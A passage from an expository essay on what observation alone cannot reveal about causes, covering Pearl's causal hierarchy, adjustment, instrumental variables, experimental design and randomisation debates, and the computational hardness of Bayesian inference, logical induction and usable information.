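The chemist who tested her compound at 500 degrees chose an informative observation and also set the temperature herself. Some questions can be answered only by intervening like this, no matter how well a reasoner chooses what to observe.

### Three explanations of one survey

Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise tend to be healthy. Exercise may improve health, or good health may make it easier to exercise. Or neither may affect the other, and both may depend on age, which the survey did not record. The table gives invented figures for each explanation.

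| | Exercise improves health | Health leads to exercise | Age affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise and are well | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Exercise and are unwell | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Don't exercise and are well | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Don't exercise and are unwell | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Are well if everyone has to exercise | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Exercise if a cure makes everyone well | 50% | 80% | 50% |

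In the age column, half the people are young. Each young person has an 89% chance of exercising and, independently, an 89% chance of being well. For older people both chances are 11%.

Each of the top four rows has the same value in every column, so the likelihood ratio between any two explanations is exactly 1, and even surveying every person on Earth would not change the odds. The bottom two rows differ across the columns because somebody intervenes. If exercise does improve health, choosing twenty people without regard to their habits and making them exercise provides on average about 5.6 bits of evidence for that explanation over either of the others, enough to turn even odds into nearly 50 to 1.

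Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, marks the difference with a *do-operator*. P(well | exercise), the probability that someone is well given that she exercises, is 80% in every column. P(well | do(exercise)), the probability that she is well if somebody makes her exercise, is 80% in one column and 50% in the others.

The survey narrows the possibilities a little. If everyone had to exercise, the 40% who already exercise and are well would still be well. The half who don't exercise now might all be well or all be unwell, so the total would lie between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, between 10% and 60% would be well if nobody could exercise. The effect of exercise could therefore be anything from 20 percentage points of harm to 80 points of benefit. With two yes-or-no variables, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

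### The causal hierarchy theorem

The survey is an instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes the world with a *structural causal model*. The model has a rule for each variable that calculates its value from other variables and unobserved background factors, and it assigns probabilities to those factors. In the model, an intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

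Such a model can be used to answer questions on three levels, which Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses this scheme and gives examples from medicine. Seeing covers what we can infer about a disease from a symptom, and doing covers whether an aspirin will cure my headache. Imagining concerns what would have happened if I had acted differently.

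The *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that, for almost every model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions on the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. For any model, another produces exactly the same observations but gives a different result for some intervention. If the variables are related, one can attribute the whole relationship to a single hidden cause, as in the age column. If they are unrelated, one can add an effect that the observations do not show.

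Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of a hidden treatment effect. Each patient has two independent, unrecorded traits, each with probability one half. In one model, the first trait determines whether she is treated and the second whether she recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the other model, doctors treat the patients who have both traits or neither. Patients with the first trait recover whether or not they are treated. Patients with only the second trait would recover if treated, but doctors don't treat them. In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first model and raise it to 75% in the second. So a treatment may work even if it is uncorrelated with recovery.

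This limit is separate from the limits on computation. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if a reasoner can represent only questions about one level, no amount of time, memory or data will let her draw conclusions about a higher level.

Just as observations alone may not settle what an intervention would do, experiments may not settle what would have happened to an individual without it. Suppose half the patients survive in both arms of a perfect trial. The drug may have no effect, or it may save the half who would otherwise have died and kill the half who would otherwise have survived. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case but survived without it in the second, yet the trial results are the same in both. Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that we can't rerun an experiment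 on people who have already had a drug to see how they would have done without it.

### Adjusting for measured causes

The theorem covers reasoners who assume nothing about how the data arose. Wang, Richardson and Robins write in *Causal Inference* (2025) that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Most of the field consists of working out which assumptions are enough. The most common method, which *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) calls *back-door adjustment*, is to compare people who are alike in whatever influenced their treatment.

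Another model from Bareinboim and colleagues shows what adjustment can do. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all of these patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. The drug protects resistant patients and kills the rest.

| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
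|---|---|---|
| All patients, as recorded | 74% | 32% |
| Patients with high blood pressure (24%) | 100% | 70% |
| Patients without it (76%) | 1.6% | 31% |
| Average of the two groups, weighted by size | 25% | 40% |

The raw records suggest that the drug raises survival by 42 percentage points. In fact, giving it to everyone would produce 15 points lower survival than giving it to nobody. The weighted averages in the last row match the true effects of those two policies exactly, although no one has run an experiment. (The doctors' own practice, under which 44% survive, is better than either.)

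The calculation works because, in this model, doctors look only at blood pressure and otherwise act at random. If they also favoured patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded this, the adjusted figures would be wrong and no one could tell from the records. The method also needs some treated and some untreated patients in each blood-pressure group.

Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. Suppose flu and broken legs are unrelated, and a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. Every patient without flu then has a broken leg, so an analyst who looks only at inpatients would find a strong link between the two conditions. She must already know something about what causes what to choose which variables to adjust for.

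### Borrowing a lottery

When the important causes are unmeasured, a reasoner can sometimes use an *instrumental variable* instead. This variable changes the treatment, is unrelated to the unmeasured causes, and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

Suppose a clinic sends a letter encouraging exercise to a randomly chosen half of a town. Of those who get the letter, 60% exercise and 54% are well, compared with 40% and 50% of the others. The letter therefore raised the share who exercise by 20 percentage points and the share who are well by 4. If the letter affected health only through exercise, and put nobody off exercising, then exercise raised the chance of being well by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, among the people the letter persuaded. The economist Joshua Angrist used the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era, which drew birthdays at random, in the same way. He estimated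 that military service had lowered white veterans' earnings by about 15% a decade later.

The weak point is the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through exercise. If the letter also mentioned diet, and this alone made 1% of people well, the estimate would be wrong by 5 percentage points. If the letter had persuaded only 2% of people to exercise, the error would be 50 points. The estimate also applies only to people the letter persuaded, who may differ from those who would have ignored it.

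### Finding the direction without intervening

Adjustment and instruments measure an effect whose direction the reasoner already knows. Other methods try to infer the direction itself from observations.

With three variables, the pattern of associations sometimes shows which variables cause which. Flu and broken legs are unrelated in the town but related among inpatients. If there are no hidden common causes, and no effects cancel exactly, this pattern arises only when the two unrelated variables both cause the third, which here is admission to hospital. Most arrangements cannot be identified this way. The associations have the same pattern whether A causes B and B causes C, C causes B and B causes A, or B causes both A and C. There are 25 ways to draw causal arrows among three variables without forming a loop. Observation can distinguish 11 groups of these arrangements but not the arrangements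 within a group, and only four groups contain a single arrangement.

In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues published LiNGAM ("linear non-Gaussian acyclic model"), a method that can work with just two variables. It uses the shape of the random noise. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus noise that is also −1 or 1. Y is then −2, 0 or 2.

- If we predict Y from X, the error is Y − X, which is just the noise. It is −1 or 1 with equal probability whatever X is.
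- If we predict X from Y, the best straight line is Y/2, and the error is X − Y/2. When Y is −2 or 2 the error is exactly 0, and when Y is 0 the error is −1 or 1.

The error in the second case is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it. Someone who thinks Y causes X must therefore suppose that the noise in X varies with Y in exactly the way that would make the data look as if X caused Y. Under LiNGAM's assumption that this does not happen, the data imply that X causes Y. If X and the noise were both normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the method could not determine which variable was the cause.

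LiNGAM also fails when a hidden cause affects both variables, and it can mislead when the relationship is curved. It may need a very large sample if the noise nearly follows a bell curve. It can't be used on the exercise survey, because each variable there is a yes or a no.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a model in which Y causes X can produce the same data, but LiNGAM excludes that model by assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the general strategy as working within a smaller set of causal models, sometimes based on expert knowledge. A Bayesian could instead keep the excluded model and give it a low prior because it requires such a coincidence. She would then have a probable direction, not a certain one, and more data of the same kind would favour that direction further.

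### What better background knowledge adds

A reasoner who knows more can rule out more models. If the survey had recorded exercise at age 20 and health at age 60, she could dismiss the idea that health at 60 caused the exercise. Someone who understands how muscles use sugar has reason, before seeing any survey, to expect exercise to affect diabetes.

In the extreme case, a reasoner knows the mechanisms themselves. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this is possible in parts of molecular biology and in Newtonian physics, where one can calculate the result of an intervention nobody has performed. For example, an astronomer can work out what the tides would be like if the Moon were closer.

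Such knowledge usually comes partly from earlier interventions. Cavendish's experiment, for instance, contributed to the astronomer's calculation. Someone who reads his results has evidence from an intervention, so the theorem does not require each reasoner to run her own experiments. A better reasoner might extract far more causal knowledge from published experiments. But if she starts from a false assumption about the mechanism, more observations like those in the survey may never correct it.

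### Seven experiments instead of ninety-nine

When background knowledge is not enough to identify causes, theory can determine how many experiments are needed. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number required to find every direct causal link among N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, the worst case requires N − 1 experiments, or 99 for 100 variables. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, each independently, the worst case requires log₂ N rounded down, plus 1, or 7 for 100 variables.

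The saving comes from testing many pairs at the same time. Take two variables, A and B:

- If the experimenter sets A and leaves B alone, she learns whether A affects B. If it doesn't, B may still affect A, or there may be no link.
- If she leaves both alone, she learns whether there is a link but, in the worst case, not its direction.
- If she sets both, she learns nothing about the link between them.

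The reasoner must therefore test every pair of variables twice, either by setting each variable in turn while leaving the other alone, or by setting just one of them in one experiment and neither in another.

She can arrange this by numbering the variables from 1 to 100 and writing each number with seven binary digits. In the first experiment she sets every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Variables 5 and 6 are 0000101 and 0000110, so she sets only variable 6 in the sixth experiment and only variable 5 in the seventh, which is enough to determine their relationship. Variables 1 and 3 are 0000001 and 0000011, so she sets only variable 3 in the sixth experiment and neither in the first, which is also enough. The scheme would fail only for a variable that she sets in every experiment, which would be number 127, outside the range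 she uses.

The count depends on strong assumptions. The experimenter must have measured every common cause of the variables, and there must be no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. Each experiment must show without error which variables are independent, and no effects may cancel exactly. She must also be able to set dozens of variables at once, which is seldom possible. Eberhardt and colleagues give a formula for smaller limits, by which she needs about 26 experiments if she can set at most ten variables at a time. They mention gene regulation as a field where researchers can suppress several genes together.

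These are also counts of experiments, not subjects, and each of the seven could need an enormous sample to detect every dependence among 100 variables. But the worst case arises only if every pair of variables is directly linked and the experiments happen to be done in an unlucky order. Fewer experiments may be enough if there are fewer links or some background knowledge. Many people learn at school that setting one variable at a time is the essence of a fair test, but this convention can lead to 92 unnecessary experiments.

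### Why Fisher drew lots

Schools also teach that a proper trial assigns treatments at random. The British statistician Ronald Fisher argued for this in the 1930s. As Eberhardt and colleagues summarise his argument, if a random device independent of everything else sets the treatment, no other cause, known or unknown, can influence who receives it.

Fisher also wanted a way to calculate how easily luck could produce a result. In his best-known example, a woman claims that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares four cups of each kind, presents them in random order, and asks her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. This calculation relies only on the order being random, so it needs no assumptions about tea or people.

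### The Bayesian case against

Many Bayesians have found this puzzling. A random number carries no information about tea or fertiliser, so how can using one improve a decision?

Kasy proves in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* that some deterministic assignment of treatments is always at least as good as drawing lots. Each possible assignment has an expected error, calculated with the experimenter's prior. Drawing lots gives her an average of these errors, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. If one assignment is better than all the others, any lottery that might pick a different one is worse.

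He illustrates this with four units, which could be four of the gardener's tomato plants. Suppose they start at 10, 11, 12 and 13 centimetres. Each plant's final height depends on its starting height, the fertiliser and some random variation. The gardener estimates the fertiliser's effect by comparing the average final heights of the treated and untreated plants.

| How she assigns the fertiliser | Expected squared error |
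|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each plant, and start again if all four match | 3.2 |
| Draw two of the four plants | 2.7 |
| Draw one of the two shorter plants and one of the two taller ones | 1.5 |
| Treat either the middle two or the outer two | 1.0 |

Each row excludes some of the less balanced assignments that the row above allows. In the last row the two groups have the same average starting height, so no bias remains. The ranking was the same in a second model, where the starting value had a nonlinear effect on the outcome, in the opposite direction.

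Kasy proves that the comparison still reveals a causal effect without random assignment, as long as the units are independent draws from the population and the assignment depends only on recorded characteristics. The key requirement is that the experimenter controls who gets the treatment by a known rule. If she has recorded nothing about the plants, all assignments of two plants look alike to her, so assigning them at random does no harm.

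He accepts that Fisher's calculation for the tea cups requires real randomisation, but replies that decision theory gives no reason to use that kind of test. He suggests that anyone who wants to use one can draw lots among several well-balanced assignments.

### A doubting audience

Kasy's experimenter needs to satisfy only herself. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, add an audience, such as a drug regulator or a journal's referees, whose members have different priors. The experimenter puts weight λ on her decision's expected payoff under her own prior, and weight 1 − λ on its expected payoff under the least favourable prior in the audience.

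If λ is 1 or close enough to it, Banerjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Kasy. With any smaller λ, randomising is the best choice once the sample is large enough. Under any prior, the decision made after a standard randomised trial of N people has an expected shortfall from the best possible decision of at most 1/√N, measured as a share of people with a good outcome. For 10,000 people this is one percentage point. A deterministic design falls short by at least (1 − λ)ξ, however large the trial, where ξ measures how much is left to learn, under the least favourable prior, about combinations of people and treatments that the design did not include. In their example, ξ is 1/8. If the experimenter weights her own prior and the audience's equally, her loss from any deterministic design is at least 1/16, so randomising is better for any sample above 256.

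Every fixed design has a critic who can fault it. If the gardener treats the two plants of middle height, a critic may believe that such plants respond unusually well to fertiliser. If she treats the other two, another critic may believe the opposite. If she draws lots instead, no critic can tell in advance which plants will be treated, so none can expect the design to mislead her by much.

Banerjee and colleagues' model fixes the worst-case prior before treatment is randomly assigned. Kasy's model lets the prior depend on the resulting assignment, which makes randomising useless. In practice, Banerjee and colleagues' model fits a regulator who approves a trial in advance, and Kasy's fits a referee who reads about the trial afterwards and notices that the treated group happened to be younger.

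In practice the two recommendations are fairly similar. Kasy suggests drawing many assignments and keeping the one with the lowest expected error, since the best of 500 draws has a better than 99% chance of being among the top 1% of assignments. By Banerjee and colleagues' formula, keeping the best of 500 raises the largest possible loss in a trial of 10,000 people from one percentage point to about five. They think better balance justifies a moderate number of redraws. But if the experimenter redraws until the balance is perfect, the design is in effect deterministic and loses the protection that randomisation gives.

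Banerjee and colleagues point out that the audience can also represent the experimenter's doubts about herself. This matters for any reasoner who suspects that her hypothesis space does not contain the truth, because Kasy's proof uses her own prior to rank the assignments and is only as good as that prior.

### One trial at a time

Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, accept that randomised trials are useful but think people trust them too much. Randomisation balances the other causes of the outcome on average over infinitely many hypothetical repetitions of the trial. In a single trial, the difference between the groups is the effect of the treatment plus the effect of any chance imbalance in those other causes.

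The gardener's forty pots show how large a chance imbalance can be. Suppose eight of her seedlings are unusually vigorous. When she draws twenty pots for the fertiliser, there is about a 24% chance that one group gets at least six of the eight. A larger trial would make such a lopsided draw less likely. If she could see which seedlings were vigorous, she could put four in each group. Laboratory scientists often know the other causes, so they can balance them in this way without randomisation.

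Even a perfectly balanced trial gives only the average effect of a treatment on the people who took part, who are often volunteers. It does not show how the treatment would work elsewhere or for any one participant. Deaton and Cartwright argue that extending the result requires knowing why the treatment works, which takes theory and other kinds of evidence. They see a trial's reliance on few assumptions as an advantage for persuading people who distrust the experimenter, but a drawback for building up a science, because the method sets aside what researchers already know.

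### The bound and the convention

The part of the experimental method that applies to every reasoner is the need for causal information from a source other than passive observation. That information can come from the reasoner's own intervention, from someone else's, or from assumptions about the mechanism. Greater intelligence may help a reasoner find a natural lottery or manage with fewer experiments, but it cannot find a difference in the exercise survey that the data do not contain.

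The case for requiring random assignment is weaker than the case for requiring intervention. Cavendish, for example, experimented without randomising. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* points out that many classical experiments in the natural sciences were deterministic and have an even better reputation than randomised trials, and that physicists who doubt a result repeat the experiment.

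Randomisation can be worthwhile even when nobody is careless or biased. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, every member of the audience is a Bayesian who updates without error, and they want the experimenter to draw lots because their priors differ. Ideal reasoners with different priors would have the same reason to want it.

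## The cost of computing the answer

An ideal reasoner knows the posterior as soon as it has the prior and the data, but a bounded reasoner still has to calculate it. The calculation was easy in the mammogram example because the doctor had only two cases to add up, cancer and no cancer. If the patient might have any combination of 100 diseases, there are 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. A computer that handled a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years to add them up.

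### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network*, or belief network, is a compact way to write down such a problem. Each variable has arrows coming from the variables it directly depends on, and a table of its probabilities given those variables. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, the tables for 100 yes-or-no variables need at most 800 numbers. But computing an answer from a compact network may still take impossibly long.

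In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, as a completed sudoku is. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof encodes a puzzle as a network. The puzzle is whether any setting of 100 switches meets every requirement on a list, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 30 is on". Nobody knows a fast method that can solve every puzzle of this kind. In the network, each switch is set by a fair coin toss, and a final variable is true if all the requirements are met and false otherwise. The probability that the final variable is true equals the number of settings that work, divided by 2^100. Anyone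 who could calculate this probability quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly, by checking whether the probability is above zero.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that rough answers can be as hard to compute as exact ones. Suppose someone had a fast method that always came within 49 percentage points of the right probability. She could use it to estimate the probability that switch 1 is on, given that all the requirements are met. If the estimate is above 50%, the true probability is above zero, so at least one solution has the switch on. If the estimate is 50% or less, at least one solution has it off. She could set the switch accordingly, do the same for the other 99, and check the result, which would solve the puzzle with only 100 crude estimates.

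Answering 50% to every question guarantees an error of at most 50 percentage points. No fast method can guarantee a noticeably smaller error on every belief network unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding only the single most probable combination of values is also NP-hard, even for several restricted kinds of network.

The "unless" remains because nobody has proved that some problems in NP lack fast solutions, although most computer scientists believe it. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a related conjecture from 1979, about which algebraic expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independent automatic checkers but no full review by human mathematicians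 was yet on record. Even if both proofs are correct, the question about NP remains open.

### What "worst case" leaves open

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but the networks a doctor needs may be much easier than the ones that encode puzzles. If 100 variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before, she can work along it one link at a time. Each link takes four multiplications, so she needs 396 for the whole chain instead of a sum over 2^100 cases.

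Sampling also works well when the test results are not too rare. The doctor could simulate 10,000 patients from the network, keep those who match her patient's test results, and count how many of them have a given disease. If one patient in 100 has those results, about 100 simulated patients remain, enough to estimate the disease's probability with a standard error of five percentage points or less. If only one patient in a trillion has that combination of results, she would need a trillion simulations to expect a single match.

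The difficulty of an inference can depend on its answer. In one Bayesian model of how people work out each other's goals, the calculation is intractable in general when a person may be pursuing many goals at once, but it becomes tractable when one combination of goals is far more probable than any other. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* accepts both hardness results but argues that research on faster inference is still worthwhile, because a method can find the difficult parts of a network and treat them separately.

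### A group hidden in a network

A problem can also resist every known fast method when it is drawn at random rather than designed to be hard. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys many examples, the best known being the *planted clique*. It starts with, say, a million people and a coin toss for each pair to decide whether they know each other. Someone then secretly chooses a group and introduces all its members to one another. The task is to find the group using only the final list of who knows whom.

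Groups in which everybody knows everybody, called *cliques*, also arise by chance, but they are small. In a very large network of n people, the largest has close to 2 log₂ n members, which is 40 for a million people. A direct count suggests that the largest is even smaller than this. There are about 2^638 ways to choose 40 people from a million, and each group of 40 contains 780 pairs, so the expected number of chance cliques of that size is 2^638 / 2^780, or 2^−142. A hidden group of somewhat over 40 would therefore stand out to anyone who could examine every possible group. But there are about 10^192 groups of 40, and although some methods are faster than trying them all, the running time of every known method still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

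Quick methods look for traces that the group leaves in the whole network. The simplest method is to count the pairs of acquaintances. A million people have about 250 billion such pairs, and that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 350,000. A hidden group of 40 adds about 390 pairs, too few to notice, while a group of 3,000 adds over two million, which is easy to detect.

A better method treats the list of acquaintances as a table of zeros and ones and extracts its strongest overall pattern. It finds groups on the order of √n people, or about 1,000 in a network of a million. The searcher can find smaller groups by guessing members. If the searcher picks someone in the group and discards everyone that person doesn't know, the network shrinks by half but still contains the whole group. Two correct guesses leave 250,000 people, which makes a group of 500 as easy to find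 as a group of 1,000 was in the full network. But the searcher doesn't know who belongs to the group, and there are half a trillion pairs to try.

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) gives a faster way to detect groups larger than about 0.33√n among n people, or 330 in a million. It takes roughly as long as multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns. For groups of between about 40 and a few hundred in a million, the data contain enough information to identify the group, but nobody has a fast way to find it. These results are for very large n, so the figures for a million are only a guide.

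The searcher here knows exactly how the network was made, so she has the correct prior and likelihoods and lacks only the calculation.

Computer scientists conjecture that no fast method works for groups much smaller than √n, but they can't prove it. Wein explains that nobody knows how to derive it even from the assumption that NP contains hard problems. The main evidence is a proof that a large family of methods, which includes counting acquaintances, triangles and other small patterns, fails below this size. The family covers most of the best fast methods for problems of this type. But in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), an algorithm from outside the family succeeded on a different problem, with noiseless data, where this sort of evidence had predicted that fast methods would fail. The planted clique is also noiseless in a sense, since every pair in the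 group is linked.

When a problem is hard in this way, Wein suggests making it easier, for example by collecting more data. So scientists who call for more data may already have enough information and need data that make the answer easier to compute.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Until a bounded reasoner finishes a calculation, she has to act on some opinion about how it will turn out. If she hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π, for example, a sensible probability for its being a 7 is 10%. The laws of probability rule this out, because they require a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever it follows from. If the digit is in fact a 7, that follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical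 Induction*.

This is the problem of logical omniscience, and it affects ordinary science as well as mathematics. For example, Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much more confident Einstein should have become in general relativity after he calculated Mercury's orbit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a partial solution that works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so 10 cents means 10%. Every day a slow theorem-prover publishes a few more proofs, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time.

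A trader *exploits* the market if it can lose only a limited amount but can gain without limit, counting every combination of truth values that the published proofs have not yet excluded. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exists. It is a weaker version of the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner, since it protects her only from strategies that are quick to compute.

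Many other properties follow from this condition. Suppose the price of a statement forever alternated between below 40 cents and above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, earning at least 20 cents per cycle at limited risk, so prices must eventually settle. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for later and later digits, a trader could profit by selling those shares, since only about a tenth of them pay out. The price therefore approaches 10 cents, provided no fast method can predict the digits. If every statement in an easily generated series is a theorem, the market eventually gives later statements a high probability, often long before the theorem-prover proves them. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability.

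To show that such a market can exist, Garrabrant and colleagues constructed one:

- A trading firm combines the strategies of all the traders, adding more each day. It gives each one a budget and a smaller share of the firm than those before it, so that the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2.
- Each day a market maker looks at the orders the firm would place at every possible price, then sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, and so on, so the firm's total gain stays below $1 forever.

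Such prices always exist. If the firm would buy a share at any price, the market maker sets the price at $1, which leaves no profit. If the firm would sell at any price, the market maker sets it at $0. Otherwise, there is a price in between at which the firm neither buys nor sells, because the rules require orders to change smoothly with the price. If some trader could exploit the market, the firm would also gain without limit, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. The market maker's prices make this impossible.

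Unlike Solomonoff induction, the construction can be written as a computer program, but it would be too slow to use. The market maker finds its prices by trying one list of prices after another, checking each one against every combination of truth values for the statements the firm is trading. With 100 statements, that is up to 2^100 combinations per list. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

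"Logical Induction" also proves that no computable formula can put an upper limit on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of a provable statement. With such a formula, a computer could determine whether any given statement has a proof by running the inductor for that long and checking its confidence. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this. The guarantee that the inductor will become confident of provable statements therefore applies only in the long run. Still, it shows that a reasoner can have orderly opinions about things she has not yet worked out, and that revising them by thinking alone need not be a mistake.

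### Information that a bounded reasoner can use

The data processing inequality implies that analysis never adds information. This seems to make thinking worthless, and for an ideal reasoner it is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed Shannon's definition to suit everyone else. They start with a set V of the methods of prediction that a particular observer is able to use. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

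I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average log loss that any method in V achieves without access to X, and the second is the lowest that any method in V achieves with access to X. If V contains every possible method, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a hallway lamp is lit whenever its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The two positions together provide one bit of information about the lamp. An observer who can only give each switch a weight and add the weights up will always do best by predicting 50%, because neither switch alone helps predict the lamp. Her usable information is therefore zero. If somebody adds a column to her records showing whether the switches differ, her usable information rises to one bit, even though the new column only repeats information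 already in the other two.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message. An observer with unlimited computing power can recover the text, so the coded message tells her as much about the enemy's plans as the text does. For anyone else, decoding creates usable information where there was almost none. One thing can also provide usable information about another when the reverse is not true. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

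Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that a transformation can only make existing information more usable. The definition doesn't account for how hard the transformation is to perform. It measures how much an observer gains from having the decoded message, but without the key she may never be able to produce that message.

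Usable information concerns one chosen quantity, such as the state of the lamp. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a bounded observer can learn from a whole dataset. They consider her shortest description of the data in two parts. The first part is a program that predicts the data within a time limit, and the second is whatever she must add to reconstruct the data from those predictions. The length of the program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure she can learn. The average length of the second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what looks random to her.

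The two can be very different from what an ideal reasoner would find. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number into, say, a million digits. To an ideal reasoner these digits contain hardly more than the secret number and a short program. To an observer with limited time and no access to the secret they are a million digits of noise with almost nothing to learn. (Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but this too is unproved.)

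AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, is an example of the opposite kind. It used no human games, and the games' rules and its training method can be described briefly, yet it ended up with a large network of learned numbers and played better than any person. An ideal reasoner could have deduced the best moves from the rules and would have learned nothing from the practice, but the computation gave bounded reasoners structure they could not otherwise have used.

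Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity roughly from how a neural network's prediction error falls during training. Suppose the error starts at 5 bits per word, falls steadily to 3 over the first million words, then stays there. The area between the error curve and its final level is one million bits, which is the estimate of how much the network has learned. The remaining 3 bits per word count as noise for that network. Unlike Shannon's measures, this estimate depends on the order of the data, and language models do learn English better from left to right than in reverse. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learned will be useful for any particular task.

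### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the order of the amino acids largely determines the shape. Measuring a shape is slow because researchers must produce and purify the protein, often crystallise it, and then analyse how it scatters X-rays, and the attempt may fail at any stage. In 2021, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, only 35% of human proteins matched any entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and many of those entries covered just a fragment.

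In principle, one could calculate a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* gives three reasons this had worked poorly even for moderate-sized proteins: the simulations take too much computing, the models of the physics are not accurate enough, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings.

Biologists found a source of information in evolution that takes less computation to use. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, even when they are far apart along the chain. Researchers can therefore infer which parts touch by lining up related proteins from many species and looking for positions that change together. They can also use the measured structures of similar proteins as a guide.

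DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, combined these sources far better than any earlier method. It was tested in 2020 at CASP14, a round of a competition in which teams are given protein sequences and have three weeks to predict the structures, which are not yet public. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged a score of 0.88 out of 1 on 96 targets. Its typical error in the backbone's position was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the distance between two neighbouring carbon atoms. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports accuracy of up to 60% for the best earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold of 2018, and almost 90% for AlphaFold 2.

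The Protein Data Bank was half a century old by then, so two more years of measured structures can explain only a small part of this jump. Some of the jump came from a larger collection of protein sequences, many of them from environmental samples. But most of AlphaFold 2's training data was available to every research group in the field. *Starting at Go* credits machine learning with using the existing information "far more efficiently". This supports Yudkowsky's claim that scientists leave much of the information in their data unused, at least in one field.

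AlphaFold 2 still relied on experiments. DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained the system on about 170,000 measured structures, the work of thousands of laboratories. An ideal reasoner who knew the physics might have needed very few of them, since she could have calculated how each protein chain folds. AlphaFold 2 used the measured structures in place of a calculation that nobody could perform, much as a larger hidden group makes up for a weaker search method.

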